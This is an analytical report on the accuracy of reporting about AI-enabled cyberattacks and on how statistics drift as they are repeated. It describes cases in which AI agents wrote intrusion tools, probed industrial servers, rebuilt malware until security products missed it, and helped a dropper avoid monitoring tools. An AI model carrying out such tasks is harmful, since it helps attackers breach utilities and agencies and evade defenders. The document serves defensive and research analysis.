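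Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial security firm, to examine the attack on a water utility serving Monterrey. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 artifacts, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. One script, written entirely by Claude, had 17,000 lines and 49 modules for tasks such as stealing passwords and moving between machines. Dragos concluded that Claude was the "primary technical executor" of the intrusion.

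While surveying the utility's office network, Claude also found a server that linked the network to industrial equipment, which the attacker apparently hadn't been looking for. Claude identified the server as important and recommended it as a target. It then researched the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker ever reached the industrial systems.

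*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single capable operator who directed every stage of the breaches at nine agencies. Dragos likewise writes that it has not observed autonomous AI compromising and disrupting industrial systems in the real world.

How much the hacker stole is less certain than how the hacker used AI. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, the state of Jalisco denied having one, and SC Media reports that the tax authority dismissed the claims too. These statements don't settle the matter, because victims have reasons to deny a breach.

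OpenAI said its tools had refused the hacker's attempts to misuse them, but Dragos found that OpenAI's GPT models had processed collected data and written structured reports in Spanish. Both accounts can be true if the models refused only some of the requests. Still, anyone who relied on OpenAI's statement would have understated AI's part in the attack.

### VoidLink and Claude Mythos

VoidLink is a set of hacking tools for Linux, the operating system that runs most cloud servers. Analysts at the security company Check Point first thought a well-resourced team had built it, but changed their minds after the developer left source code and planning documents on an exposed server. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concludes that an AI coding assistant wrote almost all of it, probably under one person's direction.

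The documents described three development teams and up to 30 weeks of work. But a test report dated 4 December 2025, about a week after the project began, already recorded a working program of more than 88,000 lines. The AI had invented the teams as part of its plan. Check Point's researchers gave the documents to the same kind of assistant and got code that resembled VoidLink's, which supports their explanation of how the developer worked.

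Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* confirms much of this using a separate cache of files. The source code contains tutorial-style comments and numbered revisions that resemble a long exchange with a language model. Elastic also found ten successive attempts to hide network connections from one diagnostic program, so the work took more trial and error than "under a week" suggests. Elastic inferred from server addresses in the control scripts that someone had used VoidLink in real operations, though this is much weaker evidence than an identified victim.

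VoidLink is AI-written malware of a high standard, though Check Point says it was not an agent-run attack. Experts at first underestimated AI's role in it, and they corrected the mistake only because the developer carelessly left evidence. Check Point asks how many other AI-built tools have left none. Check Point Research later added that the most capable users of AI leave the fewest traces in criminal forums. This doesn't show that such tools are common, but it does show that a lack of evidence means less than sceptics sometimes assume.

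Claude Mythos is evidence of AI capability rather than of an attack. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, with evidence from its own tests. CSIS recounts that Mythos found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. It produced working exploits in 72.4% of attempts. Anthropic initially gave access only to selected organisations, and its September report found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos-class models. A headline that presented Mythos as an attack would therefore be wrong about whether an attack occurred.

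The tests undermine the premise behind some of the scepticism of 2025. Ars Technica had written that automating a complex chain of tasks with so little human involvement "remains elusive". Five months later, a model was chaining several flaws into a single exploit on its own. CSIS still called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational" in the spring of 2026, because criminals had not necessarily deployed what models could do in a laboratory.

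### Anthropic's cases of September 2026

Anthropic's September report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Unlike in 2025, the company published indicators of compromise for several cyber cases, though it never conceded that leaving them out earlier had been a mistake. It also warns that it chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones.

The most important is GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its operators used AI agents to check whether security products had detected their malware. If so, the agents modified and rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it, then prepared it for use again. The group also took over systems run by at least three hotel Wi-Fi suppliers, which let it send guests to pages that delivered malware.

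Anthropic writes in one part of the report that people mostly stepped in to adjust the agents' instructions. In another part, it places GTG-20006 in the middle of the range of autonomy, with a person making each targeting decision. Both descriptions can be right, because the group automated its tools more than its choice of victims. Anthropic is also inconsistent about AI's effect on defenders. It writes that AI "has inverted the cost back onto defenders", but two sentences later says only that attackers can outpace detection "at least in theory".

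Microsoft (2026) provides partial support. In July it described the same hotel campaign and said that AI supported "a significant portion" of the operations. It attributed the campaign to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Some technical details also match. Anthropic lists Windows malware called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft describes malware that poses as a "Cloud Sync Service". Microsoft also saw the group revising its malware rapidly, which fits Anthropic's account but doesn't confirm that agents did the rebuilding.

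Microsoft's and Anthropic's accounts are not fully independent. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation, and Anthropic then described its own attribution as consistent with public reporting. Their agreement about who was responsible therefore comes close to circular reporting. CPO Magazine reports that another firm, ReliaQuest, had linked a similar campaign to a different group, one under Russia's military intelligence service. Microsoft believes the two groups use similar tactics but operate separately.

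Anthropic is the main source for the other large cases in the report.

| Case | Attackers | Reach | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Data from about 200 customers of one software provider | Set general goals; agents did nearly all the work in that theft |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Took part in intrusions; some research and data collection ran unattended |
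| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Chose targets; some agents tested and exploited them unsupervised |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 targets, with access gained to at least 14 | Chose targets and assigned tasks to agents |

In these cases people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit. Anthropic adds that autonomy and harm are separate matters, and that a person directed every step of several of the worst intrusions. People who argue about whether an attack was autonomous can therefore overlook how damaging it was. The range of attackers also weakens Saade's argument about GTG-1002, because at least one other state's spies seem to have used the same closely watched American service.

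Other companies have reported similar attacks from their own evidence. In February 2026 Amazon researchers described a small group of hackers who used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* describes two campaigns in Latin America in which AI agents worked from the first break-in through to the theft of data. Unit 42 examined an April 2026 intrusion into a Mexican transport organisation and saw signs of the trial and error typical of language models. Some of these attacks may overlap with those that Gambit found, so adding them together could count some twice. By November 2026 CISA was itself responding to AI-enabled incidents, which provided the kind of government evidence that had been missing a year earlier.

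The sceptics who doubted that AI could carry out much of a real intrusion were wrong. Outsiders still cannot verify Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, as some sceptics pointed out. The later cases make that account more plausible, but they were separate operations and cannot prove that AI did 80–90% of the work in this one.

### Real attacks, inaccurate accounts

Reporters can also describe a serious attack inaccurately. CyberScoop's story on GTG-1002 contains some of the best public detail on how much human work the campaign needed, yet its opening sentence says the hackers used Claude "to breach at least 30 different organizations". The hackers targeted those organizations but breached only a handful of them.

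Accounts also differ on how many people were behind the Mexican breaches. Live Science, citing Gambit, attributed them to "a small group of individuals", while CSIS describes one operator. The difference matters for judging how much AI helped, because breaching nine agencies is much more surprising for one person than for a team.

Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026) covers the attack on the Monterrey utility and credits Dragos for its facts. It attributes the attack to a group called "Bauxite Limeade", dates the breach to late 2024 and states that Claude provided no exploit code or direct attack tooling. Dragos says the attacker is unknown and matches no group it tracks, that the break-in happened in January 2026, and that Claude wrote the attack tools. The name and the date are confabulated. The statement about tooling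 gets Claude's role wrong and understates AI's part, because it presents the main technical executor of the intrusion as only a source of information.

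## How often the reporting is wrong

Nobody seems to know what share of reports on AI-enabled attacks contain a technical error. Sceptics cite the MIT ransomware paper, while their opponents cite reports that critics doubted but later events made more plausible. Neither side picked its cases at random, so neither can estimate a rate from them. A third possible view is therefore that the evidence cannot yet settle the question.

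The evidence on the attacks themselves is also thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review of AI risks written with guidance from more than 100 experts. Its chapter on cyberattacks gives no error rate for reports of AI-enabled attacks. It finds strong evidence that criminals and state-backed attackers use AI, but says AI's effect on the number of attacks is unknown. Recorded attacks could be rising because AI helps attackers or because defenders have become better at noticing them. Most of what is known about attackers' use of AI comes from incident reports and threat intelligence, which "rarely allow for confident attribution".

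For scams and other crimes that use AI-generated content, Bengio and colleagues found mainly databases of individual incidents and little systematic measurement. Embarrassed victims often keep quiet, so the databases miss cases. A database built from press stories also repeats any errors in those stories.

The closest substitutes for an error rate are studies of what attackers do. These studies can test a general claim, such as that AI malware is everywhere, but they can't show whether a journalist described a particular break-in correctly.

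### AI malware on real machines

Unit 42 collected its 405 AI-related samples from its parent company's malware-analysis service, published research and VirusTotal, a site where anyone can upload a file for many antivirus products to scan. It then searched the company's records for each file's fingerprint. Twelve files (3%) had appeared on customers' computers, and roughly 15 to 20 among files that customers' firewalls and security software had sent for analysis.

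Proofs of concept were the largest group among the other files. Others were known samples that companies had uploaded to test their own defences, as shown by the same organisation sending the same file several times, often during office hours. The rest were ordinary malware with an AI company's name on it. Unit 42 doesn't say how many files were of each kind. It also describes the AI-branded files as "real threats to the people who download them", which is hard to reconcile with its claim that about 97% of the samples exist only in research collections and testing environments.

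A bigger problem is that the study can't support any claim about how much AI malware was circulating in 2026. Unit 42 published it in August 2026, but the records from customers' computers end in June 2025, and Unit 42 doesn't say when it collected the samples. A file that first appeared in the autumn of 2025 could not have shown up in those records, however far it spread.

Searching by fingerprint also misses variants. Changing a single byte of a file gives it a new fingerprint, so the search would overlook a slightly altered copy of the same malware. This matters more for AI-written malware than for most, because quick variation is one of the things AI is supposed to make easier. Among the 12 files, Unit 42 itself found seven versions of the FunkSec ransomware that someone had built within six days. (Its list of fingerprints has eight FunkSec files, and only with eight does the total reach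 12.)

The study also has no comparison group. Plenty of ordinary malware on VirusTotal presumably never reaches a Palo Alto Networks customer either. If the figure for ordinary malware were also 3%, AI malware would be as successful as any other kind, but if it were 30%, AI malware would be far less successful. Unit 42 concluded that malware authors had not managed to use AI to get past defences, but the 3% figure alone doesn't establish that.

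The percentage also measures files, not victims. The most widespread of the 12 files reached more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts. It was a fake recipe-finding program called Recipe Lister, which Unit 42 counted as a "trojanized AI application". Another of the 12 imitated part of a Chinese security product, and Unit 42 counted it only because it arrived alongside AI-branded lures. Recorded Future's narrower definition requires the malware's development or behaviour to depend on generative AI. It would probably exclude both files and an unknown number of the other 393, so nobody outside Unit 42 can recalculate the percentage.

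The study is still good evidence that reports greatly overstate the number of attacks when they count each AI malware sample in public collections as an attack, since most of these files came from researchers and testers. Summaries sometimes omit or obscure this finding. For example, one by Aviatrix, a cloud security company, lists the study as a source while warning of "severe" compliance risks from agentic AI malware.

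Andy Piazza of Unit 42 has made the most direct comparison between coverage and reality. Piazza says AI-enabled campaigns appear more prominent in the media than they are among actual threats, and attributes this to market demand for stories about AI's impact and to early signs that attackers are experimenting with it. This is an experienced analyst's impression, not based on a count of stories or attacks. It also concerns the amount of coverage, not its accuracy. A hundred correct stories about one minor attack would still give readers a distorted picture.

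### Malware that only appears to use AI

Even an analyst who has the malware file can misjudge what the AI does. In March 2026 Unit 42 described a program that steals browser cookies, system information and lists of files, and contacts OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo four times as it runs. The program's log ends with a statement that its language-model integration is "100% operational". Anyone who saw those connections or read the log would think AI was central to the program.

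The code is less impressive. In one call, the program asks the model to name a technique for avoiding detection, writes the reply (something like "Random Delay") to a log file, and does nothing else with it. It also asks for the name of a method for disguising its communications, and only logs that too. It asks how long to pause, between one and five seconds, and does pause for that long, but the delay has no practical effect. Finally, it asks for a harmless-sounding message, attaches it to the stolen data, and labels the transmission as enhanced by a language model.

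Unit 42 calls this "AI theater". The calls add network traffic that could help a defender notice the malware. The malware does steal data, but by default it sends the data to an address on the victim's own machine, so its developer may only have been testing it.

Even a careless reader of Unit 42's article could get this wrong. In a list of the malware's purposes, the article says that it uses AI "to dynamically adapt its behavior in an attempt to evade detection", which describes what the malware's author apparently wanted. A news story that copied the line without the surrounding analysis would misstate how the malware works.

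The same article describes a second program whose model call does work. It is a dropper, which installs other malware. It collects a list of running programs and other details about the computer, then sends them to GPT-4 with a prompt asking whether it is safe to proceed. The model answers yes or no, with a reason and a confidence score, and the dropper acts on the answer. In one recorded exchange, the model answered no because it detected a monitoring tool. Malware authors normally write such checks as fixed lists that analysts can read, but this dropper's criteria are partly hidden in the model.

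The dropper's log falsely describes its payload as "AI-powered". The payload is Sliver, an ordinary open-source hacking tool. A report that relied on the log would overstate AI's role, while one that dismissed the program's use of AI as purely for show would understate it. Unit 42 picked these two examples from its searches of public sources, so they can't be used to estimate how common either kind is.

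### What criminals tell each other

Researchers can study attackers through underground forums even when the attackers' files never reach a victim. The largest such study is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), from the Cambridge group that uses the term "criti-hype". The researchers searched a collection of more than 100 million posts for AI-related words and kept the 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025. Two of the researchers then read about 3,200 of those discussions.

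Hughes and colleagues drew 300 forum discussions at random and another 300 by topic, and had a language model pick out about 2,600 that seemed relevant to AI-assisted coding and hacking. The model's selection contained longer and more detailed discussions, but the researchers warn that, taken alone, it would have given a "wholly misleading" picture. It was full of people talking about coding with AI, which was rare on the forums, and it missed more common uses altogether. A journalist who searches a forum for AI hacking is likely to get a similarly distorted sample.

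Most of the AI use the researchers found was dull. Fraudsters used it to fill spam websites with text, run social media bots and carry on romance scams with more victims at once. It saved some time for people who could already program, but beginners got little out of it and mostly stuck with ready-made scripts. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a model to find a new software flaw.

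They also compared the forums with the coverage of "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as having no safety limits. The press covered these products heavily, but hardly anyone on the forums described using one successfully. People who said they had developed one much-reported chatbot complained about how the media portrayed it, and wrote that it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT that anyone could reproduce. These people had reasons to play it down by then, but other users' disappointing experiences support their account. Stories that presented such chatbots as a powerful new weapon were probably repeating the sellers' advertisements.

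The researchers later extended the data to July 2026 and read another 575 discussions. They found that forum members began adopting Claude on a large scale in January for ordinary programming, much as legitimate companies did. They still saw no major disruption of the hacking side of cybercrime. The forum evidence would therefore fit a mid-2026 report that many criminals now code with AI, but not a report that AI had turned novices into capable hackers.

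In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments for 32 AI-related expressions. The posts and comments were written between February 2018 and January 2026 in nine communities on Dread, a forum reachable only through the anonymity network Tor. Only 1,102 of them, or 0.30%, contained a match. The hacking community accounted for 62% of the matches, while the communities devoted to banks and money laundering together accounted for eight matches. Mentions per month rose roughly twentyfold after ChatGPT's release, from a very low base.

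According to the paper's abstract, generative AI "saturates knowledge-building communities". A journalist who quoted this accurately would mislead readers, because even in the hacking community, where AI came up most, only 1.04% of posts and comments matched.

The true share of talk about AI could also be higher than 0.30%. The published list of search terms includes product names such as ChatGPT and Claude but not the word "AI" alone, so the search would miss a post saying "I got AI to write the letter". It may also count some posts that aren't about AI, because the list includes "KYC verification", the identity checks that banks run on customers, which needn't involve AI. People also don't mention every tool they use, and a fraudster who has a chatbot correct an email has little reason to mention it. Sundriyal and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether some communities rarely mention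 AI because they rarely use it or just because of how people talk in semi-public places.

Both studies miss the attackers who feature in the most alarming reports. Hughes and colleagues covered forums that anyone can join, which leaves out invitation-only groups and private messages, and neither study was designed to observe government hackers. Someone who has found a profitable method may also prefer to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI tools worked well, they would expect to see the tools, or guides to them, for sale on the forums. That's a good argument about products an ordinary criminal might buy, but it's weaker for a capable operator who builds a private system and profits from using it.

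### Attacks in which the AI never reaches the victim

Sophos found an operator of that sort in May 2026, while the extended Cambridge data were still accumulating. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that the company's analysts discovered a rogue device in a customer's network running about a dozen AI agents through a commercial coding assistant. The agents read published security research, extracted attack techniques and built tools to reproduce them. They tested the tools on virtual machines running security products and revised whatever the products caught. The operation produced nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 techniques. The operator, whom Sophos tracks as STAC6994, later stole data and deployed ransomware.

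Sophos found no sign that the finished malware contained any AI. An analyst who could examine only a victim's computer might never have guessed how the operator made it. Sophos knew only because the operator had left the development environment on a device the company could examine. Sophos concludes that attackers probably use AI more than any vendor can prove.

A low share of AI malware doesn't show that reports of AI-enabled attacks are false. A search for AI malware misses phishing emails that a model wrote and research that a model did on the target beforehand. It also misses agents that run on the attacker's own machines and send ordinary commands over the network, as in the GTG-1002 campaign. Attackers can also use AI after the break-in. In one ransomware case, Sophos strongly suspected that the criminals had used AI to write a report on the stolen data and its legal risks. The criminals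 showed the victim this report during negotiations to press for payment.

Suppose AI helped in 60 of 100 break-ins, by writing the phishing email in 40, researching the target in 17 and writing malware in 3. A study that looked only at malware would find AI use in 3% of the break-ins, but a newspaper would still be correct to report that AI was involved in most of them.

Sophos's conclusion about hidden AI use is sound, but it doesn't show how much hidden use there is. It is also convenient for a company that sells protection, because customers can't disprove a threat that leaves no trace. A report that claims attackers used AI can't cite use that nobody observed as evidence.

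Reporting errors can be hard to count because the sources themselves may contain overstated or inconsistent claims. In their notes, the agents claimed near-universal success against the security products, but Sophos's analysts thought the evidence did not fully support this. According to the letter that opens the report, the operator tested against Sophos, CrowdStrike and Windows Defender, each on its own machine. In the case study, one machine had Sophos, one had CrowdStrike and one had no such product. Both accounts may be true, since Windows comes with Defender, but a journalist could repeat either one.

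Another case, listed under a heading about AI-enhanced social engineering, involved a British victim who lost hundreds of thousands of pounds to a fake "AI-powered" investment platform. Sophos reports that a different person operated each of the friendly characters in the group chats, and it does not describe the criminals using AI. Someone counting cases by heading would still include this one as an AI-enabled fraud.

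### How to measure the error rate

A direct study would compare published accounts with their sources, as health researchers have already done in their field. Petroc Sumner and colleagues published a study in 2014 comparing British universities' press releases with the journal articles behind them and the news stories that followed. They coded all three for the same kinds of exaggeration and found that much of the exaggeration in the news was already in the press releases.

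A study of reporting on AI-enabled attacks would start by listing every secondary report from a fixed period that matches search terms chosen in advance. The researchers would remove identical copies and draw reports from the list at random. Two people would then separately extract each technical claim, find the primary report and decide whether it supports the claim. They would need categories for exaggeration, understatement, invented detail and claims that nobody can check. The researchers would publish every decision so that critics could dispute individual ones.

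The sample could be fairly small. For a simple random sample, the number of reports needed is about 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e², where p is the true share with an error and e is the acceptable margin. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, so about 95 of 100 such samples would give an estimate within e of p. Nobody knows p, but the required sample is largest when p is one half. In that case, a margin of 10 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 96 reports, and a margin of 5 points requires about 384.

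The formula is valid only if the reports are independent, and news stories often aren't. If the sample contained four stories about each attack, and those stories tended to share mistakes, 96 stories might provide only as much information as 40 independent ones. The margin would then be about 16 points rather than 10. Researchers could avoid this by choosing attacks at random and taking one report on each, but they would then be measuring errors per attack covered rather than per story published.

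The table shows what the coding would involve by applying it to five claims from SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, a careful news story about Unit 42's 405 samples.

| Claim in the news story | What the primary report contains | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of the 405 files surfaced on live endpoints | The same count | Supported |
| Recipe Lister spread across more than 50 organisations | The same figure | Supported |
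| Attackers are "increasingly" using AI to write delivery code | Attackers are using it; no trend given | Slight exaggeration |
| About 97% never reached a real target | The same conclusion, from one company's customers | Faithful, but the evidence is too narrow |
| AI has not improved malware's success rate (headline) | A similar conclusion, with no comparison group | Faithful, but nobody measured it |

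The story also leaves out the dates of the telemetry, so a reader would assume the figures describe 2026. This omission doesn't make any of the story's claims false, so a study that coded only claims would miss it.

The last two rows of the table show why coders would need to judge separately whether the journalist represented the primary report fairly and whether the evidence supports the claim. SecurityWeek does well on the first. A study that assessed only fair representation would also pass every newspaper that accurately repeated the MIT paper's 80% figure, so it would miss errors that began in the paper itself.

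The researchers would also have to decide what counts as a faulty report. If one error is enough, SecurityWeek's story is faulty because of the word "increasingly". Long reports would also do worse than short ones of the same quality. A writer who gets 98% of claims right has about a 10% chance of at least one error in a story with five claims, and a 33% chance in a story with twenty. It would be more useful to publish both the share of reports that are faulty and the share of claims that are wrong, and to mark the errors that would change what a defender does.

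Coders should look for understatement as carefully as for overstatement, because a study designed only to catch hype would have no category for reports that understate the AI's role. Sophos, for example, places the breach of Mexican government agencies at the "lightest touch" end of its scale, where a person uses AI to produce something and then deploys it by hand. But Dragos, which examined the attacker's files from the water utility, called Claude the primary technical executor of that intrusion.

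The third view is therefore right about the present, but anyone with a few weeks to spare could answer part of the question. Claims that rest on private evidence would remain unresolved. Suppose that of 96 reports, 20 contained a clear error and another 30 depended on something only the victim or the AI company could confirm. The true share with an error could then be anywhere from 21% to 52%, before allowing for chance in the sample, and adding more reports would not narrow that range. Only the companies could narrow it, by letting an outsider see the evidence.

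## How statistics change meaning as they are repeated

Writers who repeat a statistic usually copy the number correctly but take less care with the words that explain what was counted, among whom and compared with what. Four widely repeated numbers about AI and cyberattacks have stayed the same, or nearly the same, but their meaning has changed or could easily change.

### The 80% phishing figure

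In March 2025 KnowBe4, a company that sells email filters and security training, said in a press release that 82.6% of the phishing emails it had analysed "exhibited some use of AI" (KnowBe4, 2025). KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025) has a less careful version in large type, that 82.6% of phishing emails "utilized AI". The data cover the five months from 15 September 2024 to 14 February 2025, although the report's heading is "Six-Month Phishing Snapshot". The figure describes only phishing that Defend, KnowBe4's own filter, detected among its customers.

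KnowBe4 doesn't explain how it decided that an email involved AI, and its report gives no error rate. "Some use" could mean that a chatbot wrote the whole message, or that a person wrote it and attached a file padded with AI-generated text. KnowBe4 analyzes one such file later in the report, a ransomware sample whose padding served to confuse scanners.

KnowBe4's report also found that 76.4% of phishing attacks in 2024 had polymorphic features, meaning that criminals sent many nearly identical versions of an email so that filters couldn't block them all at once. It found some use of AI in 73.8% of that year's phishing emails and in 90.9% of the polymorphic ones. If these percentages all count the same emails, polymorphic emails that used AI made up 69.4% of the total (0.764 × 0.909). Only another 4.4% of the total used AI without being polymorphic, so KnowBe4 found AI in fewer than one in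 five of the 23.6% that weren't polymorphic.

Criminals may use AI mainly to produce variants, or KnowBe4 may have treated variation as a sign of AI. Variation would be a poor test, because spammers were randomising subject lines long before ChatGPT, and KnowBe4's examples of polymorphic subject lines end in strings such as "#0xbar#ag6qc", which a few lines of ordinary code can generate. The calculation is only suggestive, because the percentages may not share a base. KnowBe4's monthly chart of polymorphic emails peaks at 74.3%, which is impossible if the average for the year was 76.4%.

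Jack Chapman, who leads threat intelligence at KnowBe4, had earlier written that "no person or tool" could definitively tell whether a chatbot had written an attack. His comment appeared in Egress' *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2023), published before KnowBe4 bought Egress. Detection tools often needed at least 250 characters, and 44.9% of phishing emails were shorter than that. Another 26.5% had fewer than 500 characters, so the tools would work unreliably or not at all on 71.4% of attacks.

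Detection may have improved over the next 17 months. The emails may also have become longer, since KnowBe4 gives an average length of 1,058 characters in 2025, and an estimate covering many emails doesn't require certainty about each one. But KnowBe4 prints a "53.5% YoY increase" beside the 82.6%, and calculating that increase would require a comparable figure for the winter of 2023–24. Chapman said at the start of that winter that nobody could tell.

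The older report also shows that security vendors don't always talk up AI. Egress told its customers that the main problem was phishing, "not LLMs", and that it didn't matter who or what had written an attack as long as their defences could detect it.

A statistic about AI detectors also changed meaning in the press. BetaNews' *Most AI detectors can't tell if a phishing email was written* opens by claiming that nearly three-quarters of AI detectors can't recognise a phishing email written by a chatbot. Egress had estimated the share of attacks on which detectors fail, not the share of detectors, as the story's next paragraph correctly reports.

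News stories about the 82.6% figure made similar small changes. Cyber Daily's *AI-powered phishing attacks rose sharply in the last 6 months* (2025) states that the emails "contain AI-generated elements", which is more specific than "some use of AI", but gives no further evidence. MediaPost's *Phishing For AI* gives the right percentage and keeps "some use", but its headline calls the phishing emails "attacks", and a misprint gives 2004 as the start of the data.

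### How ENISA widened the figure and KnowBe4 quoted it back

The figure gained much more authority in October 2025, when the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, included it in its annual review. Deep in the text, Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025) wrote in *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* that "reportedly over 80% of all phishing emails" identified between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI "to some extent". The paraphrase is reasonable and its footnote correctly cites KnowBe4's report, but a reader has to open the footnote to learn that a single vendor identified the emails.

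The executive summary makes the much bigger claim, again with the word "reportedly", that AI-supported phishing accounts for more than 80% of "observed social engineering activity worldwide". Social engineering means tricking people, and it includes phone scams, fake CAPTCHA pages and job applicants with invented identities, all of which appear elsewhere in the same review. KnowBe4 had counted only emails. With AI in 82.6% of phishing emails, AI-supported phishing emails could make up 80% of all social engineering only if phishing emails made up about 97% of it (80 ÷ 82.6), which nobody had measured.

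KnowBe4's report doesn't support "worldwide" either, and the sentence drops "to some extent" and has no footnote. The review draws on 4,875 incidents that ENISA's analysts collected. Neighbouring percentages in the summary come from that collection, so a reader would easily assume that this one does too. Only the word "reportedly" suggests otherwise. Version 1.2 of the review, from January 2026, still contains both wordings.

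People repeated different versions of the claim, depending on which page of the review they had read. *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report* (Paganini, 2025) quotes the body text with both "reportedly" and "to some extent", which keeps the narrower claim intact. ENISA used the worldwide version in its publicity for European Cybersecurity Month, a campaign aimed at the general public. That version also appears word for word in *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

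On 17 October 2025, KnowBe4, the company that had produced the figure, repeated it in a blog post titled *Phishing Remains the Top Initial Access Vector in Cyberattacks Across Europe*. The post describes ENISA's findings and then invites readers to see a demonstration of a KnowBe4 product. It quotes the sentence about social engineering worldwide as ENISA's and doesn't mention that the number came from KnowBe4. The writer may not have recognised the number, since ENISA had rounded it and attached it to a different claim.

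This is circular reporting. By late November 2025, someone checking the 80% figure could have found it at an EU agency, a think tank and a security company, and reasonably concluded that three organisations agreed. All three were repeating the result of one company's undisclosed test on its own customers' email. The company's second version of the claim was also much broader than its first, and carried an EU agency's name.

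ENISA's publicity, CFR's article and KnowBe4's blog post all kept the word "reportedly" from ENISA's review, but it did little to help readers because it no longer identified the source. "According to KnowBe4" would have let them find the report and notice that it describes no test. It would also have shown that KnowBe4's blog post was repeating the company's own claim.

### The 54% and 12% click rates

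The claim that AI makes phishing 4.5 times more effective has better evidence, because the researchers explain what they did. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 101 volunteers into four groups, sent them emails, and recorded who clicked on a link.

One group received emails from an automated system. An AI agent searched the web for each person and compiled a profile of their work, interests and colleagues, and a language model then wrote an email based on the profile. In this group, 54% of people clicked. The click rate was 56% in a second group, whose emails came from the same system but were improved by a person, and 54% in a third group, which received an email written by human experts. The rate in the control group was 12%.

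The AI did exactly as well as the human experts. The factor of 4.5 comes from comparing the AI's emails with the control email, which was adapted spam. Heiding and colleagues started from messages in their own inboxes, but email programs kept blocking the messages, so they made the text gradually less suspicious until it got through. The final version mentioned a research seminar, which made it slightly relevant to people at universities. Their introduction instead describes the control emails as scam emails from online databases.

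The experts had used a single email for their whole group. It offered a research collaboration, appeared to come from a well-known university and included the recipient's name. It did as well as emails from an AI that had researched every person individually. Much of the gap between 54% and 12% therefore probably reflects how well an email suits its reader, rather than whether a person or an AI wrote it. This fits with *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, a 2026 paper on the same kind of attack, which cites four earlier works for the finding that personalised phishing generally beats the untargeted kind. The paper's own experiment compares AI-written emails with real examples of targeted phishing, which is a fairer comparison than spam, but it measures how suspicious people find the emails and not whether they click.

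The experiment was also small. With about 25 people in each group, 12% is three people and 54% is 13 or 14. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.5 to 14, so the AI's emails very probably beat the spam, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The volunteers also weren't typical office workers. They had told the researchers their affiliation and field of work and agreed to receive marketing emails based on that information, so a message about their research would have surprised them less than it would most people.

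At the next step, Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2025) left out the human experts. It said that 54% of recipients clicked on AI-automated phishing emails, "compared to 12% for standard attempts", but not that the experts' emails did just as well. The report does credit the study, but the reference number comes two sentences later, after a claim about profits, and the entry at the back mentions only the profits. The report's opening pages describe 5 billion emails screened every day, so a reader who saw the click rates without a reference beside them would naturally think that Microsoft had measured them on that scale.

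Microsoft's *AI's double-edged influence* (2025), an infographic based on the report, shows the 54% and 12% without naming the study they came from, an experiment on 101 volunteers. Its only endnote attributes all data, unless otherwise stated, to Microsoft's incident-response team, so the figures appear to come from investigations of real attacks.

Later writers had to guess what "standard attempts" meant. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* attributes the numbers to The Register, a technology news site. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* also credits The Register but quotes Microsoft's report as well. The email company Paubox covered the finding in *Microsoft*, and CSIS used it in its analysis of AI-enabled threats. The table shows how each source described the emails that 12% of people clicked on.

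| Source | The emails with a 12% click rate |
|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Spam, reworked until email programs accepted it |
| Microsoft | "standard attempts" |
| SC Media | "conventional phishing attempts" |
| CSIS | "traditionally crafted counterparts" |
| PC Gamer (headline) | "human ones" |
| Paubox | Emails "written manually" |

SC Media's phrase is defensible, but as vague as Microsoft's. The last two phrases are wrong, because the emails that human experts wrote for the study had a 54% click rate. CSIS's phrase would lead most readers to the same mistake. CSIS also wrote that Microsoft "has found" the effect, and Paubox wrote that Microsoft's report "measured" it, although Microsoft had only cited it.

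*AI Phishing Rises by 450%*, published by the Ukrainian news site 112.ua, credits another site, Korrespondent.net. Its headline presents a difference in click rates as growth in the amount of phishing. The percentage is also wrong, since 4.5 times as many is an increase of 350%. The story describes Microsoft's report as citing The Register, when The Register was reporting on Microsoft.

Leaving out the human experts made AI look far better than people at writing phishing emails. It also hid the result that should worry defenders most, which is that the AI system could do work comparable to the experts' for each target separately, at little cost. The experts' single email worked because everyone in the group was a student or researcher, and Heiding and colleagues doubted that it would work on a large and varied audience. They estimated that using AI to tailor emails to each target could make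 phishing up to 50 times more profitable for criminals with many targets. Microsoft's sentence about profits conveys this fairly well, but people who remember only "4.5 times" miss it.

### CrowdStrike's 89%

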